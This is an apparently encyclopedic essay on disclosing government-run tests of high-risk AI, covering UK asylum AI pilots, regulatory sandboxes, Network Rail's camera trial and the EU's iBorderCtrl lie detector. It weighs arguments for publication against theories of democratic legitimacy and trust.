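# Public disclosure of government-run tests of high-risk AI, and democratic legitimacy

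## Kinds of government-run AI testing and what legitimacy means

Public disclosure of government-run AI tests means releasing information about AI trials that a public authority pays for, supervises or carries out. The trials discussed here involve systems whose failure could seriously harm people, in fields such as policing, border control, transport and finance. They often take place before anyone has decided to use the system widely. People debate how much outsiders should learn about these trials, when they should learn it, and whether that knowledge gives people a real chance to object.

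Between May and December 2024, for example, the UK Home Office, which is in charge of immigration, tested two AI tools on live asylum cases. One summarised claimants' interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages, and the other let officials search the ministry's notes on conditions in claimants' home countries. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), published the following April, reports that technical specialists rejected 9% of the interview summaries as inaccurate or incomplete before any decision-maker used them. A year later, when a member of Parliament asked how applicants find out about the use of AI, the Home Office minister Alex Norris (2026) replied in *Asylum*, a written answer, that the ministry releases no details of its processes or tools to claimants. Norris added that AI had not changed this practice, so presumably nobody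 told the claimants in the 2024 pilots either.

### Four roles for a government

Who holds the documents about a test depends largely on what the government was doing in it.

Sometimes the government only funds the test, while a company, university or consortium builds and tries the system. The state can then demand as much information as the grant terms allow. The European Union funded iBorderCtrl, an automated lie detector for border crossings, in this way. The OECD overview *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* describes an Israeli fund that gives grants to firms taking part in AI trials and legal advice to the regulators who run them. The Israeli state can therefore fund and supervise the same test.

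When a government acts as a supervisor, a company runs the test while a regulator sets conditions, watches and advises. Spain opened a scheme of this kind in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, as Marcelin explained in *AI regulatory sandboxes* for the European Parliament's research service. High-risk systems are those in fields such as hiring or policing on which EU law places strict requirements. In this kind of testing, the company that developed the system (the provider) has the raw results, and the regulator has whatever the company reports to it.

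In the asylum pilots, the Home Office was the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, rather than a funder or supervisor. It therefore held nearly all the important information about them, including the case logs, rejected summaries and staff surveys. But a deployer may know little about the underlying model. According to *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a June 2026 briefing by the British digital-rights campaign Open Rights Group, both asylum tools run on GPT-4o, a model made by the American company OpenAI.

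Finally, a government can evaluate a company's model that it doesn't plan to use. British and American government institutes do this with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, sometimes before release. Singapore launched a looser version in July 2025, in which specialist testers examine companies' AI applications and the findings feed into official guidance. An earlier pilot brought together 17 deployers from nine countries and 16 testing firms. One chatbot leaked confidential information when a tester wrote to it in Mandarin, although it handled English questions safely. The OECD described the flaw without naming the chatbot or its owner, so readers can't tell which product to avoid.

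### Sandboxes and real-world testing

The regulatory sandbox comes from British financial regulation. In November 2015 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) sent the Treasury a plan for a "safe space" in which businesses could try new products without immediately facing all the usual regulatory consequences. The FCA took its first applications in June 2016, for two six-month test periods a year, according to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*. One of the first examples, in the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), was a hypothetical firm that would use an algorithm to give financial advice to a limited number of customers, with human advisers reviewing the advice before any transaction went through. During a test, the FCA could license a firm for testing only, waive particular rules, or promise in writing not to take enforcement action.

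The plan was much less specific about what the public and customers would be told. After each test, the firm would submit a final report to the FCA, but the FCA's outline of the procedure had no step for publishing it. The FCA considered allowing tests only on customers who had given informed consent, as in clinical trials, but preferred to set safeguards case by case. Where the safeguards were strong enough, it was open to tests on customers who did not know they were taking part.

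Regulators have since adopted the idea in energy, transport, health and AI, and the term is now used more loosely. By February 2025 the Datasphere Initiative, a policy organisation, had counted more than 60 sandboxes for AI, data and technology worldwide, and the OECD acknowledges that no definition is universally accepted. The core meaning is still fairly stable. A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a public authority lets a developer test a new system for a limited time under its supervision. The authority may also relax some rules, but it does not have to. The legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier notes in *Experimental regulation for AI governance with regulatory sandboxes* (2025) that Norway's data protection authority, which runs one of Europe's best-known sandboxes, grants no exemptions from the law.

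Real-world testing is the temporary testing of a system on real people or in real settings before anyone sells it or puts it into regular use. It differs from a sandbox, which is an arrangement with a regulator, though a firm advising actual customers under the FCA's supervision is doing both. Either can also occur without the other. The FCA proposed a "virtual sandbox", in which firms would try their products on public or shared data without entering the market, and the Home Office tried its tools on live claims as an ordinary internal pilot. The EU's AI Act treats sandboxes and real-world tests as separate instruments and permits some real-world tests outside any sandbox. Nathan Genicot and Thiago Guimaraes Moraes, whose analysis Ruschemeier summarises, regard those outside tests mainly as a last step before sale, from which regulators learn little.

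### What an authority can disclose, and when

Marcelin reports that researchers divide a sandbox into phases before, during and after testing. Information about any AI test falls into the same phases.

Before a test starts, an authority can disclose that it is planned, its purpose and legal basis, the test plan (how many people, where, what will count as success) and an assessment of the risks. Some of this is simple information. In Israel, the ministry responsible for trials of self-driving cars must publish who is taking part, how many vehicles they have and which roads or areas they will use. Risk assessments are more substantial. Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that the Home Office had completed an equality assessment and a data protection assessment before the asylum pilots began, but two months later the Open Rights Group reported that the ministry had published neither. Norris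 did say that the ministry intended to publish an updated equality assessment once both tools were in operation, which would be too late for anyone to use it to comment on whether the pilots should go ahead.

While a test is running, the facts that matter are accidents, wrong outputs that affected somebody, changes to the software or the scope of the trial, and suspensions. The asylum pilots had at least one natural point for a public update, between their two phases. Sixty decision-makers used the summary tool for eight weeks in May and June 2024, and 45 used it for another eight weeks in September and October. An outsider would have wanted to know what the first phase had found and whether the developers had changed the tool before the second. The Home Office published its evaluation six months after the second phase ended and did not say in it whether the developers had changed the tool.

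The results, the error rates and the decision about what to do next come after the test. In a sandbox, much of this goes into an exit report on what the participants did, found and learned. The Home Office's evaluation is a comparable and fairly informative document for an internal pilot. Officials with the summary tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group, and quality checks on a sample of decisions showed no clear difference between the groups. The ministry warned that all its methods relied on self-reporting and that the pilots were too small to test fully for different effects on different groups of claimants.

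Readers need more than a single figure to interpret an error rate. The Home Office did not say how many summaries its 9% error rate was based on, or separate false summaries from incomplete ones. Specialists had also checked every summary in advance, so the reassuring result on decision quality applies to summaries that had passed that check. It is weak evidence about a tool used daily without one.

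Outsiders can find it hard to learn even what the government decided after a test. The Open Rights Group dates the full introduction of the summary tool to April 2026, but Norris told Parliament on 28 April that it was not yet fully operational.

### Who gets to see it

Proactive disclosure means publishing information without being asked for it. The asylum evaluation was published this way, as are the Israeli road lists. The UK government also keeps a public register of algorithmic tools in the public sector, but the Open Rights Group could not find either of the asylum tools in it.

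Access on request is slower and depends on somebody suspecting that there is something to ask for. Network Rail, the state-owned company that runs Britain's railway infrastructure, began a trial of AI cameras at major stations in 2022. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained documents about the trial through a freedom-of-information request, and the press reported on it in June 2024 (Lancefield, 2024, *Network Rail denies using AI cameras to detect passengers’ emotions*). Network Rail had written that the system could assess whether passengers were happy, sad or angry, and that this might help to "maximise advertising and retail revenue". A spokesperson denied that any emotion analysis took place. The company did send images to Amazon's recognition software to estimate passengers' age and gender, but that part of the trial had ended by the time of the press reports.

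Authorities can also refuse requests under confidentiality exceptions, which legally allow them to withhold information on grounds such as trade secrets or public security. The Open Rights Group said in *New report*, an October 2026 press release, that British officials routinely cite national security when they refuse or black out documents about AI in the immigration system. The group campaigns against these systems, and the release gives no count to support "routinely".

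An authority may also disclose a test only to a parliament or a regulator. In the FCA's original procedure, the final report went only to the regulator. When a member asks a parliamentary question, however, anyone can read the answer, and much of what outsiders know about the treatment of asylum claimants came from such answers.

None of these routes guarantees that the people in the test will hear about it. The Home Office published its evaluation online but told claimants nothing about the tools used in their own cases. An authority can also get consent from every test subject without publishing anything.

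### Democratic legitimacy

A public decision has democratic legitimacy when people have good reason to accept it because they could influence, examine and contest it. Political scientists usually divide legitimacy into parts. Fritz Scharpf, writing about government in general in 1970 and later about the European Union, distinguished input from output legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from participation, in which citizens vote and make demands and their representatives respond. Output legitimacy comes from policies that solve the problems they are meant to solve. In 2013, Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* added throughput legitimacy, which is the quality of the process between input and output. This includes whether officials are competent and answerable, whether outsiders can see what they are doing, and whether affected groups get a hearing.

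Output legitimacy is the easiest kind to judge in the asylum pilots because the time savings and quality checks are public. Input legitimacy is weak because most asylum seekers cannot vote in British elections, so any influence they have comes through members of Parliament and campaigners who take up their cause. Disclosure is part of throughput legitimacy, where the record is mixed. The government has published an evaluation with its methods, but it has not published the risk assessments and does not notify claimants.

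Scharpf's input and output legitimacy can partly offset each other. Voters may forgive a poor result from a policy they chose, or accept a good policy they had little say in. Schmidt argues that a scrupulous process, or throughput, will not persuade people to accept bad results or a lack of any say, but a corrupt, biased or incompetent process can discredit both a good result and a popular mandate.

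Transparency and accountability are easily confused aspects of throughput. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, describe transparency as access to information about officials' decisions and how they make them. Accountability also requires an official to give information to a forum that discusses it, after which reward or punishment may follow. The forum may be a group of experts, a parliament or the public. A regulator that reads a confidential test report and shuts the trial down has held a company to account without any public transparency. A ministry is transparent but hardly accountable if it publishes everything and then carries on regardless of the response. Schmidt and Wood give the European Central Bank as an in-between case, because it must explain itself to the European Parliament, which has no power to punish it.

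Jens Steffek objects that throughput adds nothing of substance to input and output legitimacy, and doubts that popular anger at European institutions has much to do with procedure. Schmidt and Wood largely grant that good procedure cannot secure legitimacy alone, but defend the concept as a complement to the other two. That more modest claim is enough to make throughput useful for judging a test. A test often ends before there are substantial results, and voters seldom have a chance to approve it, so much of what people can judge is the process.

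Legitimacy here means legitimacy that an authority deserves, which is a separate question from whether people believe in it and requires different evidence. A survey can measure how far the public trusts a police force's camera trial, but only the trial's rules, records and avenues of complaint can show whether that trust is warranted. Passengers who had never heard of Network Rail's cameras did not complain about them, but their silence was no sign that the trial was acceptable. People may also distrust a careful, well-documented test because they distrust the ministry responsible for it.

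One account of how an authority comes to deserve legitimacy starts with public argument. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas traced the idea to the coffee houses, salons and newspapers of eighteenth-century Europe, where private citizens began to discuss affairs of state and to expect rulers to justify themselves. In this kind of discussion, people are supposed to judge an argument by the quality of its reasons, regardless of the speaker's rank. Habermas later built on this idea to argue that a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a free and reasoned discussion. In everyday practice, "public critical discourse" approximates this test. People outside an authority ask for its reasons, check them against evidence and dispute them, and the authority responds with more than an assertion that it is right. Habermas contrasted this with publicity in the advertising sense,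 where an institution displays itself to an audience that can show approval but has no way to argue back.

Actual discussions fall short of the ideal, most obviously in who takes part. Owen Parker, whose critique Schmidt and Wood discuss, observes that what people can say in such forums depends on who gets into them. An asylum claimant who does not know that software summarised their interview cannot say that the summary was wrong.

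The argument over the asylum tools has some of the features Habermas had in mind. In June 2026 the Open Rights Group called on the government to suspend both tools, partly on the basis of the Home Office's own figures, including one showing that 23% of caseworkers lacked full confidence in the summaries. Anyone can check that figure. The Home Office had reported that the survey drew 26 responses, so 23% is six people, which is a reason to look further but hardly enough to judge the tool. The group had also asked for the prompt, the written instructions for how the model should summarise an interview. The Home Office refused, so the debate about why some summaries left things out has continued without it.

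## The arguments for and against publishing test plans and results

People on both sides of whether the Home Office should have released its prompt draw on broader views about what an authority should publish. Supporters of disclosure argue partly from what a government owes the people in a test and partly from what outsiders can do with the information. Opponents mostly argue from consequences. They expect companies to stay away, officials and developers to speak less openly, and readers to misuse or misunderstand what is published.

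### Duties to the people in the test

One argument for disclosure starts from the idea that trying out a new technology on people is an experiment on them, whatever the organisers call it. The Delft philosopher van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks. A new bridge of a familiar design isn't experimental in this sense, but Google Glass, the company's camera-equipped spectacles, was. Laboratory tests and forecasts leave some effects undiscovered, so society finds them out by using the technology. The argument then runs as follows:

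1. Trying an experimental technology on people in real settings is an experiment on those people.
2. Anyone who experiments on people has to respect their autonomy, which means at least telling them about the experiment and giving them some say in it.
3. An authority that tries an experimental AI system on people therefore has to tell them about the test and give them some say in it.

In medicine, respect for autonomy usually takes the form of individual informed consent, and the engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed the same principle for technology. Van de Poel thinks it fits technology badly. Experimenters often can't find everyone a technology might affect. Even if they could, each person would have a veto, however much everyone else stood to gain. The facts people need to give informed consent may also not be known until the experiment is run.

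He therefore replaces individual consent with several of the 16 conditions in his framework. The subjects must know about the experiment, be able to influence how the organisers set up, run and stop it, and be able to withdraw. A body with democratic legitimacy must also approve it. A majority could still vote to sacrifice a few people for the common good, so other conditions protect vulnerable groups and call for a fair distribution of the risks. The asylum pilots did poorly by this standard, because the claimants presumably knew nothing about the tools and so could not influence the pilots or withdraw from them.

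Critics can reply that notifying people and letting them withdraw is often unworkable outside a laboratory. In *Prototype Ethics*, a dissertation on testing technology in everyday settings, Mollen (2025) wants ethical rules for such tests but argues that organisers can't uphold informed consent or the right to withdraw without severely altering the practice. A trial on a nightlife street includes everyone who walks past, so the researchers may not know who their subjects are, and people can withdraw only by avoiding the street. Telling people about a test can also distort the results. The "Informed consent" section of *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on social research in the digital age, gives the example of Emotional Contagion, an experiment on the moods of Facebook users, who might have behaved differently if they had known about it.

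These objections are stronger against individual consent than against publication. *Bit by Bit* suggests several substitutes for individual consent: researchers can make their work public and let people opt out, ask groups that represent the participants for consent, or tell participants afterwards if advance notice would ruin the study. The difficulty of contacting people also varies a lot between tests. Police can't write to everyone who will walk past a street camera, but the Home Office knew the identity of every claimant in its pilots.

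Surprisingly, the 16 conditions in Van de Poel's framework include no duty to register an experiment or publish its results. He based the framework partly on codes for medical research, including the Declaration of Helsinki, which requires researchers to register each study in a public database and publish the outcome. He may have left these duties out because he has in mind the gradual spread of a technology through society, which often has no identifiable experimenter to carry them out. A government trial has an experimenter, a start date and a written plan, so the medical rules seem to fit it quite well.

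### Public money

Taxpayers fund government tests, so they have a claim to know about them even when the tests don't affect them personally. They may question how the government spends their money, or whether anyone should develop the technology at all, whether or not it works. They can't raise these questions about a project they have never heard of, so the government should disclose it. Patrick Breyer, then a German member of the European Parliament, used an argument of this kind in his lawsuit over the iBorderCtrl documents, and the judges had to weigh it against the developers' commercial interests.

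The argument is most persuasive early in a project because of what van de Poel, following David Collingridge, calls the control dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't know what it will do to society. By the time they know, it may be so entrenched that they can hardly undo the damage. A taxpayer who first hears about an automated lie detector when border guards are already using it has missed the chance to object while the project was easiest to change.

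One objection is that taxpayers have already been represented, since elected representatives approved the research budget and couldn't reasonably hold a public debate on every grant. Early debate may also be ill-informed. Van de Poel gives the example of nanotechnology, where "grey goo", a scenario in which tiny self-copying robots consume all the matter on the planet, drew attention away from more likely problems. These are reasons not to give the public a veto over each grant, but they are weak reasons not to publish what each project is for, what it costs and who is doing it, which takes about a page. People also speculate less as test results come out, so concern about ill-informed debate is, if anything, a reason to publish results sooner.

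### Errors, favours and lessons

Publication may also improve the tests. A developer wants its system to succeed, and a regulator has limited staff and has already agreed to the test. Outsiders know different things and have less to lose from bad results, so they should find some faults that both have missed. The Irish law professor Ahern (2025) supports the point about regulators in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, noting that supervising an AI sandbox takes a great deal of staff time, technical knowledge, and expertise in safety, ethics and fundamental rights.

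Outsiders make mistakes too, and some have an interest in making a test look bad. For example, the Open Rights Group overstated the significance of a very small staff survey from the asylum pilots, but readers could see this because the Home Office had published the number of responses. Readers of a partial leak may lack the figures they need to check such claims.

Another argument for publication is that it would expose favouritism. In a sandbox, officials work closely with a few selected companies, and their help is valuable. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports a major study in which participants in the FCA's financial sandbox raised significantly more capital after joining than comparable firms did. Officials who spend months with a company may also come to see things its way, which economists call regulatory capture. Governments also compete for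 AI businesses, and Ahern expects some companies to choose whichever national sandbox has a reputation for being easy. Competitors and voters can object to favourable treatment only if they know about it, so the authority should publish what help it gives and which companies receive it.

The nearest evidence on how much publication would help is about corruption, which is cruder than capture. Open Government Partnership's *Is Transparency the Best Disinfectant?* (2018) pooled 56 empirical studies and found that transparency reduces government corruption by a significant but small amount. Publishing budgets and putting information online had substantially larger effects than freedom-of-information laws, which is mild evidence that routine publication works better than waiting for requests. The journal version of the analysis, Chen and Ganapati's *Do transparency mechanisms reduce government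 corruption?* (2023), reports a stronger effect on subjective measures of corruption than on objective ones, so some of the benefit may be that governments look cleaner.

A captured regulator can also publish a flawless report, because capture shows mostly in the questions the regulator didn't ask the company. A list of all applicants, the reasons for any rejections, and any leniency each participant received would be more useful for detecting capture than a description of one successful project.

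Finally, publication can help companies outside the sandbox. Ahern describes sandboxes as very expensive to run and directly helpful only to the firms inside them. If the public pays for officials to work out how an unclear law applies to one product, other developers should get the answer as well. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *How can AI regulatory sandboxes realise their potential under the AI Act?* borrows a motto for this from Norway's data protection authority, "Help many by helping one". The institute, a German non-profit, would admit companies only if they agreed in advance to let key findings be published.

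However, publishing results that help other firms can harm the firm that took part. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank supported by member companies, interviewed regulators and other people involved in sandboxes. CIPL's *Learning from Practice* (2025) lists the loss of a "first mover advantage" among the reasons firms hesitate to take part. It also warns that exit reports may achieve little unless regulators build the lessons into their wider practice. The conflict between the participant's interests and those of other firms is less severe than it looks, because other firms often most need the regulator's interpretation of the law, which does not belong to the participant.

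### Existence, results and design

The strength of an objection to disclosure depends on what the authority would disclose. It could disclose that a test exists, including who is running it, where and why; the risks it expected and the results it got; or the technical design, such as the code, the training data and the score at which a system raises an alarm. People arguing about "transparency" often don't distinguish between these. An official can then cite the secrecy of source code as a reason to withhold a risk assessment, and a campaigner can spend years trying to get code that the public would learn very little from.

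In *Beyond Transparency*, the Oxford political theorist Pamuk argues that technical disclosure is a poor tool for democratic control. Ordinary citizens and most officials can't interpret it, so it gives power to unelected AI experts from private companies, who can obscure a model as easily as explain it. She wants governments to justify the whole decision system in terms the public can understand: how it distributes benefits and burdens, by what politically chosen standard, and who is responsible. One of her examples is the US State Department's policy, announced in March 2025, of using AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for support for terrorist groups. Publishing the phrases the software weights most heavily wouldn't show whether the policy was fair or who should answer for its mistakes.

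Pamuk writes about systems that governments already use, but her point also applies to tests. To judge the asylum pilots, a claimant's lawyer would want to know which kinds of facts the summaries left out and who decided that rejecting 9% of the summaries was tolerable. The model's internal numbers wouldn't help. Some technical details can be useful to the public, though. The prompt is part of the technical design, but it presumably consists of ordinary written instructions that a lawyer could read in a few minutes.

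### Would companies stay away?

The main practical objection to disclosure is that it could drive companies away from regulatory sandboxes, leaving regulators, and therefore the public, knowing less than before. Ahern's article contains the most careful version of this objection. Companies can choose whether to enter a sandbox. Those that do may have to show their algorithms and trade secrets to officials who also deal with their competitors, and they may reveal that they are far from complying with the law. If they fear the consequences, they can test elsewhere. EU law lets them run some real-world tests outside a sandbox, and private firms sell sandbox-like services that don't involve regulators.

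Much of this fear is about what the regulator will see. A company that doesn't want officials to discover its shortcomings will stay away even if the officials publish nothing. Ahern also lists deterrents unrelated to secrecy: for most participants the sandbox can't relax the law, it can't certify a product, and the company remains liable if the test harms somebody. If companies weigh all these factors together, an authority could offset the deterrent effect of a publication rule by offering something else they want, such as faster advice.

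There is little evidence on how much confidentiality matters to companies. CIPL reports that they worry about commercial secrets and bad publicity, but it doesn't say how many stayed away for those reasons. Spain promised applicants "a strict regime of permanent confidentiality" for their business secrets and the data they supplied, and it received 44 applications. Companies will therefore apply when a government promises secrecy, but nobody knows how many would have applied without the promise. Ahern notes a general shortage of empirical research on whether sandboxes work, and The Regulatory Review counted only one of the EU's 27 member states with an AI sandbox running in May 2026, which left little to compare. Researchers could learn more by comparing applications before and after a regulator changed its publication rules, or by asking companies why they decided against applying.

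Recommendations from groups close to the industry are perhaps more telling. CIPL has corporate members and takes their worries seriously, yet it advises regulators to publish exit reports or summaries. The appliedAI Institute for Europe lists the disclosure of confidential information as a barrier for small firms, but it still wants public reports to be mandatory, on a standard template with a public part and a confidential part. Neither seems to expect that publishing the main findings would stop companies from using the sandboxes.

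The force of the objection also depends on the government's role. A start-up that enters a sandbox for free advice can easily leave. A company that hopes to sell software to a ministry or a police force has much more to gain from a trial. A government that is funding a test or trying out a product for its own use can therefore insist on publication with less risk of driving the company away.

### Candour, misuse and early results

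Officials learn most from a test when a developer admits what isn't working. A developer that expects its admissions to appear in a public report will choose its words more carefully, and officials may do the same, so publication could leave everyone less well informed. CIPL recommends formal confidentiality agreements for this reason. This is a good argument for keeping drafts, emails and meeting notes private, at least for a time, but a weaker one against publishing conclusions. The possibility of a critical public report would still give a developer a reason to be guarded, but a company talking to its regulator already has one, because the regulator may later act on what it hears. A promise not to fine companies for problems they report in good faith might do more for candour than secrecy would.

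Another worry is that criminals could use published details to avoid a detection system, and rivals could use them to copy it. Pamuk mentions trade secrets and the risk of "gaming" among the usual arguments against opening up an algorithm. Both arguments apply mainly to technical design. A fraudster would benefit from knowing which transaction size triggers an alert, but not from knowing how often alerts wrongly flag innocent people.

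There are exceptions at the other levels. A wanted person might avoid a street if the police announce a camera trial there, and some findings about the most capable AI models are themselves dangerous to publish. In the police case, delaying publication often solves the problem, because knowing where a camera was doesn't help a wanted person a month after the trial ends.

The objection about early results, by contrast, applies directly to publishing results. Pilots are small and short, developers keep changing the system, and newspapers tend to drop the caveats. The public might reject a promising tool, or embrace a bad one, because of a number that a larger trial would have overturned. The asylum pilots were too small to support a headline calling the tools either "fair" or "biased".

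When a government withholds noisy pilot results, insiders can still rely on them. If a ministry thinks its pilot data are good enough to justify a larger trial or a purchase, they are good enough to publish with their limitations. Medicine also has small and misleading studies, and the Declaration of Helsinki calls for researchers to register studies in advance and publish the results. A public test plan commits an authority to a measure of success before it knows the results, and makes it easier to notice when results are missing. Without a plan, an authority can publish only the pilots that went well, which would mislead the public far more than a single noisy figure.

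### A false appearance of control

Some critics worry that disclosure will achieve nothing while appearing to achieve something. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), argue that seeing inside a system is different from understanding it or having the power to change it. Organisations can bury the important facts in a mass of documents, and people may become cynical if they learn of wrongdoing that nobody then corrects. According to The Regulatory Review, critics of sandboxes similarly say that the model creates a façade of regulatory legitimacy without dealing adequately with systemic risk. Publishing a report could make that façade more convincing.

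Some psychological evidence supports this concern. *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* (Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, 2024) found that people who believed they could get an explanation of an algorithm felt they understood it better, even if they never read the explanation. This could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. The researchers work on consumer psychology, so the result may not fully apply to government. Still, a citizen might hear that a police trial has a public report and stop worrying, without knowing that the report leaves out the error rate.

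Secrecy wouldn't remove the façade, though. A company can advertise that it has been through a government sandbox whether or not the regulator publishes anything, and the investors who put more money into the FCA's participants may have been responding to that kind of signal. The signal would be more accurate if the regulator reported what it didn't examine. Ananny and Crawford's argument is about disclosure without accountability. It is a reason for an authority to say who will respond to criticism and by when, and for readers to be suspicious of an authority that doesn't.

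### Does openness make people trust a test?

Governments often promote transparency as a way to win trust. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht observe in *Artificial intelligence transparency and public decision making* that researchers in the AI debate have mostly asked whether transparency leads to better decisions, and have paid far less attention to whether it leads the public to see those decisions as legitimate. There is a good deal of evidence about government in general, and it shows that transparency has a small average effect on trust. *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (2022) combined 436 estimates from 49 studies and found a positive average effect of 0.13. The effect was weaker for transparency about decision-making, the kind most relevant here.

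Even that average may be too high. In a review for a thesis at Bocconi University, Ripamonti notes that many observational studies measure transparency and trust using the same source or dataset. A person who likes the government may well call it both open and trustworthy, which creates a correlation even if openness has no effect on trust. Experiments avoid this problem by controlling who gets the information, and their results are more ambiguous.

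Jenny de Fine Licht and her colleagues ran an influential experiment on transparency and legitimacy in 2014. Participants read about a school that was adopting new rules of conduct. Some also read the reasons for the rules, and others read about the deliberations that had led to them. Reading the reasons made people more willing to accept the decision, but reading about the deliberations didn't. In some of de Fine Licht's experiments, transparency reduced perceived legitimacy, especially when the subject was contested.

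Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues (2019), in *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, tested this for three Dutch regulators. They recruited 1,546 people to match the adult population by age, sex and education, and assigned them to questions about the financial markets authority, the health care inspectorate or the education inspectorate. A control group read only a general description of the agency. Everyone else read that the agency had caught an organisation breaking the rules, given it a second chance and later imposed a sanction. Some of them also learned how the agency had decided to impose the sanction, some learned why, and some learned both.

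People who read about the decision trusted the agency modestly more than the control group did. The type of information people received accounted for about 2% of the variation in trust (partial eta-squared = 0.020), after setting aside the variation due to the choice of agency. The effect was clear for the two inspectorates but not statistically significant for the financial authority. Giving reasons for the decision had an extra effect only for the education inspectorate. The researchers suggest that people find it harder to relate to an agency in an abstract, technical field. Only 28% of respondents had a reasonably good idea of what the financial authority does, compared with 59% for the education inspectorate. If that explanation is right, a regulator of AI should expect only a small gain in trust, if any, from publishing its decisions.

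The experiment also can't separate the effect of openness from the effect of learning that the agency had acted against a rule-breaker, because the control group read about no decision. Three of the six authors worked for the agencies in the study, which is a possible conflict of interest but doesn't make the findings wrong.

Later experiments dealt with algorithms directly. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) asked people to imagine a refused visa or a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the algorithm's decision increased trust more than making the algorithm accessible, and some of the trust extended to the human official, but the effects weren't consistent across the two scenarios. According to FORRT's catalogue of replications, Fang and colleagues repeated the study in 2025 with mixed results, confirming that explanations increase trust but finding that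 access matters too.

In *Explaining Algorithms*, Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026) surveyed nationally representative samples in France, Germany and Italy. Each respondent judged six systems, from finance to public services, with or without a short non-technical explanation. The explanations made people modestly more willing to let the systems take decisions, but worries about privacy persisted. The effect came mostly from warmer attitudes towards the systems and less from changes in what people believed about them, which counts against the view that disclosure works by informing people.

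Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) also concluded that explaining a police software recommendation in any form increased trust. Their Dutch study, *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, included two experiments, the second with 1,005 participants. They suggest that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain itself, whatever the explanation contains.

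### Trust and deserved legitimacy

If almost any explanation raises trust, a rise in trust is poor evidence that the explanation was good. A police force could gain as much trust from a friendly paragraph that avoids its error rates as from an honest account of them. Likewise, when an authority publishes the results of a badly run test and people trust it less, disclosure has worked, even though it would look like a failure in a survey of trust. The Living Library's *Does transparency lead to trust?* makes the more general point that citizens are sometimes better off not trusting their government.

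The experiments give officials little reason to expect gratitude for openness, but they also don't support the idea that openness usually destroys trust. They matter less to the argument about publication than they might seem to, because most of the arguments for disclosure don't depend on trust. Van de Poel's subjects would have a right to know about an experiment even if the news alarmed them, and a lawyer can use a published error rate to challenge a decision whether or not the rate reassures the public.

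Survey experiments also leave out most of what would make an authority deserve its legitimacy. Participants read a short text about a decision that usually doesn't affect them and answer questions straight afterwards. When researchers write the regulator's explanation themselves, participants can't discover that it is false, complain to an ombudsman or get the test stopped.

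## The court fight over iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded lie detector

The EU's courts considered the taxpayer's argument for disclosure in Patrick Breyer's lawsuit over iBorderCtrl, the automated lie detector for the EU's land borders. Breyer, a digital-rights activist who was not yet a member of the European Parliament, requested the project's documents in November 2018, while the project was still running. The courts gave their final ruling in September 2023, four years after it ended.

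### How the lie detector worked

The EU paid the project's entire cost of about €4.5 million through Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020. The project ran from September 2016 to August 2019, according to *iBorderCtrl*, a profile by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. The partners included Manchester Metropolitan University, several technology companies, the Hungarian police and the Latvian and Polish border guards. The EU's Research Executive Agency managed the grant and received the partners' reports, so it held a large file on a system it had not built and did not plan to use.

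The partners designed a two-stage border check. A traveller from outside the EU would first register at home, upload a passport, visa and proof of funds, and answer an animated border guard's questions on webcam. Software would look for signs of lying and combine them with other information in a risk score. At the border, a guard with a portable device would see the score, check the traveller's face, fingerprints and palm veins, and examine high-risk travellers more closely.

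*The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) reconstructs from public documents how the lie detector worked. The software cut the video into one-second segments and turned each into 38 numbers, for things such as left-eye blinks, facial reddening and head movements. A neural network trained on truthful and deceptive examples scored each segment, and the score for a question was the average across all segments of the answer.

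The examples came from 32 people, 22 of them men and 22 of them white Europeans, who acted out roles in a laboratory. Some played truthful travellers. Others received a false identity and packed a suitcase that contained soap powder as pretend drugs. Each person answered 13 questions, and the recordings yielded 86,586 sets of numbers. Because sets from the same person resemble each other, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent examples would. When the developers tested the network on people who were not in its training data, they reported an accuracy of 73.66% for deception and 75.55% for truthfulness.

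These figures probably wouldn't hold up at a border, where the liars aren't actors and have something to lose. The researchers Kristina Suchotzki and Matthias Gamer wrote in 2024 that nobody seemed to have tested the system on larger, independent samples before the EU funded the project. They also reported that decades of research had found no behaviour that reliably separates liars from people telling the truth.

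Even if the figures held up, the system would be a poor screening tool, because most travellers are honest. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik make this argument with Bayesian statistics, and a simple example illustrates it. Suppose 100 out of every 100,000 travellers lie. The software would catch about 74 of them, but it would also flag 24.45% of the honest travellers, which is more than 24,000 people. Only about one in 330 of the people it flagged would be a liar. Under the partners' plan, a guard would still make the decision, so a false alarm would usually mean a longer check and an unfounded suspicion.

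Much less is known about the pilots. *AI-controlled checks to boost security* (January 2019), a news item from the EU's research information service, CORDIS, announced that six-month trials would soon begin at four crossing points in Greece, Latvia and Hungary. The partners' final summary, in CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, mentions two phases of pilots and "some very interesting and promising results", but gives neither accuracy figures nor the number of travellers who took part. According to Biometric Update, a trade news site, the border guards reportedly did not use the system to refuse anyone entry.

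It is unclear who the test subjects were. The agency told the court that only border guards and project staff could take part. Breyer responded with website extracts as evidence that anyone could. The judges admitted the extracts but did not settle the question.

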